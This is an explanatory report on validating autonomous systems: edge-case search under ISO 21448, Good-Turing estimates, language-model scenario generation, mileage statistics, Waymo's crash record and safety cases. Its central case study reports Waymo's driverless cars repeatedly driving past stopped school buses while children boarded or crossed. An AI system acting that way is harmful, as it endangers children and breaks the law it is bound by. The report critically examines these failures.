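Nobody can list every condition a machine will meet, so developers keep looking for the ones they missed, before and after release. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for dangers that arise when nothing is broken, divides situations into four groups to organise this search.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car stops for a person on a crossing, as it did in tests | Area 2: low sun hides a traffic light, and the engineers know it |
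| Unknown | Area 4: a llama on the road, which nobody tested but the car would avoid | Area 3: a man carrying a mattress, before anyone discovers that the camera misses him |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous groups during development. When they discover a situation in area 3, it moves to area 2. They can then change the design so the car copes with it, which moves it to area 1, or keep the car away from it. For either, they need to find the triggering condition, which is the circumstance that exposes the weakness, such as the height of the sun.

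*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes the standard's steps. Developers first define the system and the risk they will accept, then look for weaknesses and triggering conditions, and change the design until the estimated risk is acceptable. They then test the known hazardous situations and explore for unknown ones. After release, they monitor the system and feed new problems back into the process.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area refers to the number of situations in it, not their risk. A thousand unknown situations that each cause a scratched bumper once a century pose less risk than one that kills somebody every month. The standard therefore calls for developers to evaluate each known risk and to show by statistical testing that the remaining unknown risk is small enough.

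### Many small risks

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, doubts that fixing surprises one at a time can shrink area 3 enough. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) gives an early version of the argument. A heavy tail is a huge number of situations that are each very rare but together carry much of the risk.

Suppose a fleet drives a million kilometres a week and meets ten dangerous surprises each week, and its engineers fix each kind of surprise perfectly the first time it happens. If there are ten equally common kinds, about 2 per cent of the risk remains after four weeks. If there are 10,000 equally common kinds, each occurs about once in 1,000 weeks, and 95 per cent of the risk remains after a year. Halving the risk takes more than 13 years. A fleet ten times as large would need 16 months, but either fleet would meet about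 5,000 dangerous surprises before the risk halved.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that a company may be unable to afford to find enough of the unknown hazards, even if all its evidence on the known ones looks good.

Many of these situations contain only ordinary things. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop at the fixed sign, then go when the way is clear, but it should wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns it round. Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, so the difficulty lies in how they combine.

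How slow progress will be depends on the shape of the tail, which Koopman's essay does not measure, and on how much each fix covers. If one fix dealt with 100 related kinds of surprise, the fleet with 10,000 kinds would halve its risk in about seven weeks. Some fixes are this broad. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions, which helped with any object the software could not classify reliably. Retraining a network on more pictures of one situation may cover far fewer kinds of surprise.

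### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers can estimate how often a machine will meet something new without knowing what it will be. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of events.

If a fleet has recorded 10,000 events and 50 types appear only once among them, the chance that the next event will be of an unrecorded type is about 50/10,000, or 0.5 per cent. An event picked at random from the 10,000 has a type missing from the other 9,999 only if it is one of the 50 that occurred once. The next event on the road is compared with 10,000 events instead of 9,999, so its chance of being a new type is almost the same.

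The estimate also helps show how heavy the tail is. Suppose the fleet records another 10,000 events, doubling the data. If only five types have now appeared exactly once, the chance that the next event is a new type has fallen to 0.025 per cent, and the search is nearly complete. If 90 types have appeared exactly once, the chance is still 0.45 per cent, and the extra data has barely reduced it.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. "Pedestrian crossing" might appear 3,000 times in the fleet's records, while "pedestrian crossing at dusk in rain with an umbrella" appears once. If finer descriptions raise the number of types seen only once from 50 to 2,000, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 20 per cent, although the cars have seen the same things. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with motion sensors that people wore during activities such as walking.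 Sorting 1,533 short recordings by activity gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding how vigorously the person moved gave 78.

Pal and colleagues also count types with too few examples to learn from. When they divided the sensor data still more finely, about 95 per cent of it belonged to types with fewer than five examples. They found the same share in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, but a high share is expected with so few records and so many possible codes. The useful division is the coarsest one that still separates situations the machine handles differently.

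The formula assumes that future events come from the same mixture as past ones, so it becomes unreliable in a new city or in the first snow of winter. It also counts harmless novelties, such as the llama, along with dangerous ones. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each type of event by how bad a failure would be, but someone has to choose the weights.

### Searching before release

Structured hazard analysis needs no data. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts draw the machine as a set of controllers and the commands they give, including commands from people. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. They then work backwards to possible causes.

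If a driverless car has stopped for a school bus, the command "proceed" is dangerous while the bus has its stop arm out. The car might still give the command because a camera missed the arm, because the planner put another goal first, or because a remote worker wrongly told it that the way was clear. A team could write this scenario down before building the car, though it is easier to think of with hindsight. The method's weakness is that it produces a great many scenarios, but only a few are edge cases.

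Data from cars already on the road can show how often situations occur and which ones occur together. Linked situations can coincide more often than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest. Suppose 1 per cent of driving takes place in fog and 1 per cent involves a stationary queue ahead. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 1 part in 10,000 of driving. But fog causes queues, and if queues occur in 5 per cent of foggy driving, the true figure is 1 in 2,000. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* warns that developers must allow for this dependence when they argue that a triggering condition is rare. Fleet data can also miss events, because a car that detects nothing wrong may not flag them for review.

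In simulation, developers can search for failures deliberately. A program might vary a cyclist's speed and starting point and the angle of the sun, then score each run by how close the car came to hitting the cyclist. It keeps the runs with the smallest gaps, changes them slightly and repeats until the car fails. This finds failures far faster than random sampling, but it does not show how often they would happen on the road.

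### Letting language models write the tests

Language models can use general knowledge to invent scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system that does this on a single laptop. The system tests a simulated robot in a circular room. The robot learned to navigate by trial and error. It has a seven-beam lidar and must visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles.

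1. One language model reads a description of the robot, the room and the safety requirements, and writes scenarios in batches of four. Each specifies up to ten extra obstacles and up to 20 tiles.
2. A different model criticises each scenario, and the first model revises it. When one model did both jobs, the researchers found that it tended to approve its own work.
3. The robot attempts the scenario in simulation.
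4. If it does badly, for example by crashing more than 24 times or reaching less than three-quarters of the tiles on average, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise it writes something unlike its recent ones.

The researchers then group the failures and look for common triggering conditions. They report that the system found edge cases and hazards at a higher rate than baseline methods of generating scenarios. It needed no examples of earlier failures, an advantage over methods that start from crash reports.

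It is much less clear how far this result applies to real machines. The rule in step 4 selects scenarios in which the robot fails, but a robot can fail for uninteresting reasons, such as being sent to a tile that obstacles completely surround. The second model's criticism should remove some of these scenarios, but that model checks them against a written description of an artificial room. A street scenario can be subtly wrong in far more ways, such as including a pedestrian who changes direction faster than a person can.

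The 2023 review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* notes that the SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) standard implicitly requires scenarios for full automated driving to cover the real world. Generated scenarios might each be plausible but together miss whole kinds of real incidents. Developers could test for this by withholding a set of real incidents from the language model and checking whether it generates anything similar. They would also need road data to estimate the risk posed by the failures they find. An unrealistic scenario can still be useful if it exposes a programming error, because engineers can fix the error without knowing how often it would occur.

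### Waymo and the school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to stop.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software it later recalls; most cars get it in mid-September |
| 22 September | A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
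| 17 October | The US road-safety regulator opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district demands that Waymo stop driving at school-run hours |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | The regulator opens a query into whether the recall worked |

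The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator, describes the Atlanta incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

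The Austin school district documented 19 violations by late November using cameras on its buses. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations.

Waymo explains the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The fix gave priority to staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

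Austin's lawyers wrote on 20 November that five violations had occurred since Waymo's letter of 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some or all of the five may have involved cars that did not yet have it, but this cannot explain the incident in January.

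*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report that gives no probable cause, describes how an empty Waymo car passed a school bus. The oncoming car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

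This failure differed from the one in the recall filing, because the car had waited correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo may have removed only one of several causes of the hazard. Koopman says in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the cars did not visibly stop or even slow down, which does not fit Waymo's account of cars that stopped and then moved off. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district also counts violations from the first week of classes in August, which would predate the wide release of the software that Waymo blamed.

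### Did the fix work?

NHTSA has opened a new query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess whether the remedy was adequate. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA keeps the total confidential and that opening a query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

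The two statements are compatible. The update was completed about two months after the faulty software's wide release, and the query came almost a year later. If 20 incidents had occurred in the first period and 30 in the second, 60 per cent would have come after the update, even though the monthly rate had fallen by about three-quarters. Austin's count rose by only five between late November and mid-January, but that period included the Christmas holidays.

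Still, the update did not end the problem, because most of the citations came after it. Citations are also a poor measure of success because they depend on cameras, which many school districts may not have. The best measure would be the monthly share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars passed illegally. Waymo is well placed to calculate this from its own recordings, if the software recognises the buses.

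Waymo said in December that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman disputes this by comparing violation rates. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, equal to about 1 per cent of the area's roughly 700,000 residents, while Waymo had 24 violations with 200 cars, or 12 per cent.

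That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a robotaxi drives many more miles than a private car. NHTSA's figures from October 2025 imply that a Waymo vehicle averages about 1,000 miles a week, while a typical American car covers perhaps 230. If both meet stopped buses in proportion to their mileage, Waymo's violation rate was nearly three times the human rate, rather than twelve times. But most of those 24 violations happened before Waymo finished the update, so they are little help in judging its claim for the new software.

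### Rare or foreseeable?

Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in a system's training data, however common it is in the world. By that definition, any mistake a car makes without an equipment fault, including these, involves an edge case. This helps engineers decide where to add data, but it doesn't help determine whether a company should have foreseen the problem.

A stopped school bus is foreseeable. It appears on the same streets at the same times every school day, it has flashing lights, and the traffic code covers it. Waymo had foreseen it, since its cars had features for dealing with school buses. The interaction between a new prediction method and an old courtesy rule was harder to predict, but a test with a stationary car, a stopped bus and an extended arm, repeated with small variations, might well have revealed it without anyone predicting it first. In the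 standard's terms, the August release moved a situation from area 1 into area 3, and nobody noticed until the cars were on the road.

Koopman argues that Waymo should then have put stopped school buses outside its operational design domain until it could handle them. Austin made a similar request, asking Waymo not to drive from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. or from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. The request would have halted its service for more than eight hours a day, including the rush hours, and many of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses.

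Those drawbacks are real, but Waymo had narrower options. Koopman suggests avoiding school bus stops at their scheduled times, which school districts publish. Waymo has also accepted restrictions for other faults. In 2026, it tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy for cars that might drive into standing water, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA notice. The case for a temporary limit around school buses was at least as strong, because children were in the road and the first fix had not ended the violations.

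### Checking a fix for new faults

The recalled behaviour was a side effect of an update, so a repair needs to be tested as carefully as any other change. Engineers rerun earlier tests on the new version, which they call regression testing, and compare the results case by case because a total score can hide new failures. Suppose the old software fails 300 of 10,000 scenarios, and the new version passes 200 of those but fails 50 that the old one passed. Total failures have fallen by half, but all 50 new ones might involve school buses.

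Some tests should cover situations where the fix could cause the wrong behavior. Waymo updated its cars to stay still for a school bus even if they seemed to be in the way. Useful tests would therefore include a fire engine that needs to get past the waiting car, because the old courtesy rule of moving out of the way had a purpose.

Learned components also need to be tested on fresh examples. If engineers train a network on all of Austin's videos, good results on those videos may mean only that the network has memorised them, so engineers should hold some back for testing. Retraining may also fail to remove the behaviour. Koopman speculates that this happens more with end-to-end learning, in which one large network handles everything from camera image to steering, because engineers cannot easily tell which data would change a particular behaviour. It is not known whether this explains Waymo's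 trouble.

After testing, a company can release the update to a few cars at a time and watch for problems, as Waymo did over less than two weeks. Suppose the old software wrongly passed one stopped bus in 1,000, and the updated cars together meet 200 stopped buses a day. Over ten days they would meet 2,000, and the old software would have wrongly passed two of them on average. Even if the fix did nothing, there would be about a 14 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes. A rarer side effect of the update could easily go unnoticed for months.

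Updates also weaken the evidence a company already has, and Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update potentially invalidates earlier driving experience. Discarding the whole record after each update would be excessive, since correcting the map of one district leaves most of it valid. But Waymo's August release changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, which affects almost every decision they make in traffic.

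## How much testing would show that a system is safe?

It takes a very long record to show that a machine rarely kills anyone, even if its software never changes. Deaths are so rare per mile that a short record without a death proves little.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a machine has a probability *p* of failing in each trial, that the trials are independent, and that it completes *n* of them without a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−*np*) when *p* is small. The largest *p* that leaves the clean record at least a 5 per cent chance satisfies

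exp(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

If a system passes *n* tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. For example, if a robot's emergency stop works 3,000 times in a row, its maker can state with 95 per cent confidence that the stop fails no more than once in 1,000 uses.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars, using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show that their rate is no higher. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million.

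A car that merely matches human drivers will almost certainly fail this test.

| Car's true death rate | Chance of 275 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 22% |
| A tenth of the human rate | 74% |

Small improvements are the hardest to demonstrate. If a car's death rate is 20 per cent below the human rate, 5 billion miles of driving would produce about 44 deaths, compared with 54 for human drivers, and there would be only about a 50 per cent chance of a statistically convincing result. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release.

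### One failure in a billion hours

The target in aviation is much stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that some safety-critical systems had to average less than one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 34 years.

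Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined two ways around this. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how failures become rarer as engineers remove faults, but they also need far too much testing. The other approach is to have separate teams each write a version of the same program. If two versions each failed once in 30,000 hours, and did so independently, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing can measure how often each version fails, but it can't confirm that the failures are independent, because a shared error that appeared once in 100 million hours would exceed the target failure rate tenfold and still be far too rare to find.

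In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* found that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, supports stronger claims but still falls short of such targets. Airliners fly safely with critical software, which shows that careful engineering can produce very reliable systems, though nobody could have demonstrated that reliability by testing beforehand.

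The amount of testing needed depends on the target failure rate. With 100 machines, it would take about four months to show that a continuously working function meets the lowest integrity level in IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, which allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. For the highest level, it would take more than 300 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing at that level but also says that such testing can hardly demonstrate the required reliability.

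### Changing software and new places

The rule of three assumes that the machine and its surroundings stay the same. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that Waymo, then giving 50,000 paid rides a week, would need over 20 years without a death to show a rate below one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Waymo has since grown to about 4 million miles a week, so it can cover RAND's 275 million miles in 16 months. But if only miles driven on the same software counted, Waymo would have to go those 16 months without an update.

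Waymo instead pools all its software releases, arguing that smaller groups would weaken the statistics and that most of the miles are recent anyway. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the average benefit of the service, but a poor way to detect a bad release. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes for two weeks, the extra crashes, about five, would raise Waymo's all-time total by about 3 per cent.

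New surroundings raise the same problem. Waymo (2026) reported that after 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, its cars had 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that their performance carried over to a different road layout, but it does not show how they would perform in snow, which is rare in all five metropolitan areas in the data.

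### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with police-reported crashes in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The comparison excludes freeways.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made a separate comparison using 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). The researchers read the crash descriptions that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Rates in the table are per million miles.

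| Study and outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo: airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| IIHS: police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–75% |
| IIHS: non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% | 68–89% |

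Waymo plots its intervals in charts. The intervals in its three rows above were calculated from the crash counts implied by its percentages, about 183, 80 and 3. The calculation treats the human crash rate as exact, which makes little difference because the human benchmark covers billions of miles.

Of Waymo's three outcomes, serious injury or death has the widest interval because it is based on only about three crashes. Single cities have even less data. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15 per cent of the time.

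The IIHS analysis is independent of Waymo, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash descriptions, some of which were partly redacted. Judging which crashes were reportable is also subjective. To be cautious, Teoh and colleagues counted every "maybe" as reportable.

### Are the comparisons fair?

Most objections concern the human figures used for comparison. Quartz (2026) reports the criticism that Waymo's cars travel only on mapped urban roads. Waymo replies that it leaves freeways out of the human figures too, and gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

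The remaining differences may favour either Waymo or human drivers. In the IIHS data, 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives more at night, when crash rates are higher, the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. But nearly half of its crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent for humans. If its cars spend more time on slow streets, they are less likely to be in crashes that cause serious injuries.

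The choice of human benchmark can matter more than statistical uncertainty. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives dense districts more weight, whereas IIHS includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. The IIHS study found that Waymo had only 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, though Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that inconsistent reporting may affect that figure.

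Waymo would have 55 per cent fewer injury crashes even on a harsh test, which compares its overall injury rate of 0.67 with the lower IIHS human rate of 1.49. Waymo's figure includes every alleged injury, while the human figure includes only those in police records.

Unreported human crashes are a smaller problem. Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes and corrects for this. Without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes falls from 82 to about 74 per cent. The airbag comparison uses no correction and also shows an 82 per cent reduction.

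Empty cars create another bias. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. This probably exaggerates the reduction in injuries, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. But it cannot explain the 68 per cent reduction in police-reportable crashes, which include crashes that damaged only property.

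Streetsblog USA calls the human standard "way too low" because average drivers include drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not by itself make a car safe. Waymo argues that comparing its cars with the average serves a different purpose, which is to measure what they change on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, made with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than people driving recent car models. That comparison addresses differences between vehicles, but not between careful and careless drivers.

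Crash rates also count crashes that a car could do little to avoid. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 crashes with an injury or airbag deployment, from a period when Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes.

The evidence strongly supports the conclusion that Waymo has a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers on the kinds of streets where it has driven. The size of the reduction is less certain. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) limits its conclusion to "a limited scale" and calls for better federal data. The results are also weak evidence about other companies, which publish few or no mileage figures.

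A low crash rate also does not capture every kind of dangerous behaviour. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, but such violations count towards the crash rate only if they lead to a crash.

### What the data can say about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in RAND's estimate, but that estimate applies only to a fleet that has had no deaths over that distance.

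The IIHS data allow a rough check. Counting each vehicle separately, human drivers in its study areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than RAND's rate partly because a two-car crash that kills one person counts twice. Waymo's crash rate should be compared with this per-vehicle rate because it is also the number of vehicles in crashes divided by the miles they drove. Counting each human crash only once would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe.

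At the human rate of 2.2 involvements in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a fleet would average 1.1 over 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found none for Waymo, but a fleet with the human rate would also have had none over that distance about a third of the time.

At the human rate, there would be about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes with serious injury or death over that distance, but don't show how many were fatal.

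| Fatal crashes among the three | 95% upper bound on the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7.8 |

A count of zero or one would suggest a fatality rate below the human rate, while two or three would not settle the question. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from earlier years and excludes Atlanta. The true number may also be higher than three, because Waymo does not classify a crash as serious until it has the police report.

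The large fall in serious injuries makes a higher death rate unlikely but does not rule it out, because a machine could have few serious crashes but an unusually large share of them could be fatal. Unlike individual drivers, a whole fleet can also fail at once if a faulty update affects every car on the same day. Hundreds of millions of ordinary miles give no useful upper bound on the damage such an update could do.

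### Simulation

Simulation lets developers repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without endangering anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every simulated crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results support the claim that the cars avoid common causes of death, such as speeding. They cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that the software might cause, because every reconstruction starts from a crash involving human drivers.

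A simulator is useful only if it predicts what would happen on the road. If it overestimates the tyres' grip, for example, it may show a car stopping in time when the real car would hit the obstacle.

Engineers check a simulator's realism by running the same manoeuvre in it and on a test track, then comparing stopping distances and paths. They also compare how often the perception software detects objects in real and simulated images. They can also use the simulator to predict the rate of hard braking in a new district before the cars drive there. When a simulator replays recorded traffic, the recorded drivers do not react to the new software. If the software brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind may drive straight through the simulated one. The simulator then needs models of how people respond, and engineers need to check those models too.

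Even with a realistic simulator, random sampling wastes most of its runs on uneventful driving. Importance sampling simulates dangerous events more often, then weights the results to correct for their increased frequency. If *f*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x* on the road and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the simulator, each failure in situation *x* has weight *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*).

For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out at the last moment in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the car hits 1 in 100 of those pedestrians. The true collision rate is then one in a million encounters.

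1. The simulator makes the pedestrian step out in half of 10,000 runs, or 5,000 times.
2. The car hits about 50 of them.
3. Each collision gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002.
4. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million.

Random sampling would need about 50 million runs to produce as many collisions. This saving depends on knowing which encounters are dangerous. If the car also fails in 1 in 100,000 ordinary encounters, for a reason nobody suspected, the 5,000 ordinary runs will miss that failure about 95 per cent of the time. When they do, the estimate will be one-eleventh of the true value. The estimate will also be wrong if pedestrians step out more often than they do in the road data.

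### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three leaves out what engineers know before the test. Bayesian inference expresses that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. The result can depend heavily on the prior. For example, an assessor who starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, and then sees a machine run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000.

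A complete prior is hard to justify for a machine that rarely fails. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief from the assessor, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a target *ε*. It then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among those consistent with that belief.

Suppose that the assessor wants to show that the rate is no higher than a limit *p*, which is above *ε*, and has prior confidence *θ* that the target is met. In the worst case, the rate is exactly *ε* with probability *θ* and just above *p* otherwise. After *n* miles without a failure, confidence that the rate is within the limit is

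*θ*·exp(−*εn*) / [*θ*·exp(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)·exp(−*pn*)].

Let *p* be RAND's human death rate and *ε* a tenth of it. The miles without a death needed for 95 per cent confidence are then:

| Prior confidence that the car meets the target | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strong evidence from design and simulation can therefore replace much of the driving, but a weak prior does not reduce the amount needed. The 90 per cent figure itself needs support from evidence that other people can examine, which a safety case is meant to provide, because an assessor who is too optimistic will accept too short a test.

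A related method suits machines with a simple safeguard. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that an assessor usually cannot know a system's true probability of failure, but the system's structure can make it easy to calculate the probability given the evidence. Littlewood and Rushby consider a complex part backed up by a part simple enough that it may contain no faults. The chance that both fail on a given occasion is at most the chance that the complex part fails multiplied by the chance that the simple part contains a fault.

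If a learned controller fails in 1 of 10,000 dangerous situations and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its safeguard has any fault, the chance that both fail in a dangerous situation is at most 1 in 10 million. This bound does not require the two parts to fail independently, because a safeguard with no faults never fails, whatever the controller does. But the safeguard's sensors and the rules it enforces must be free of faults, as well as its program.

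### Why insulin pumps are easier to test

Randomised trials can measure how well an insulin system controls glucose because every participant produces useful data every day. Suppose a new controller raises the time people spend in the target range by 10 percentage points, and individual results have a standard deviation of 12 points. A trial with about 23 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

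Random assignment also avoids the arguments about Waymo's human benchmark, because chance alone decides who gets which device. A ride-hailing company with both human drivers and robotaxis could likewise assign suitable trips at random. At Waymo's published rates, 5 million miles in each group would produce about 19 injury crashes with human drivers and three with robotaxis. The trial would still provide almost no evidence about deaths, since human drivers would be involved in only about 0.1 fatal crashes over that distance.

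The same limit applies to insulin systems, where emergencies such as ketoacidosis are rare. A trial would need roughly 2,500 patient-years in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the rate from one case per 100 patient-years. A national patient register could supply that much data, but ordinary trials are far too small. Even a trial of that size can miss a manufacturing fault. Abbott traced false low glucose readings from its sensors to one production line, so a trial that used sensors from another line would have missed the fault.

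## How does a safety case argue that a system is safe enough?

A safety case breaks the broad claim that a machine is safe into narrower claims until somebody can check each one against evidence. Crash records, simulations and track tests each support part of the broad claim, and the safety case shows how this evidence combines to support it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops within one second". Evidence, such as a test log, establishes facts that people can trust. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. A safety case also states its context, such as the operational design domain, and its assumptions, which the argument relies on but does not prove.

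Many industries draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles contain claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and circles contain evidence. Rounded boxes give context, and ovals marked "A" give assumptions. A small diamond under a goal means nobody has supported it yet.

### A case for a warehouse robot

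Suppose a company wants to use a wheeled robot that carries bins at 2 metres per second among warehouse workers. Part of its safety case might look like this.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The robot is acceptably safe to work in this warehouse |
| Context | One mapped building, trained adults, top speed 2 m/s |
| Strategy | Deal with each identified hazard in turn |
| Goal 1 | The robot stops before it reaches a person walking towards it |
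| Goal 1.1 | The robot detects anyone within 3 m ahead |
| Goal 1.2 | The robot comes to a stand within 1 second of detecting a person |
| Evidence for 1.2 | Log of 3,000 test stops, the slowest taking 0.98 s |
| Assumptions | People walk at up to 1.6 m/s; the floor is dry |

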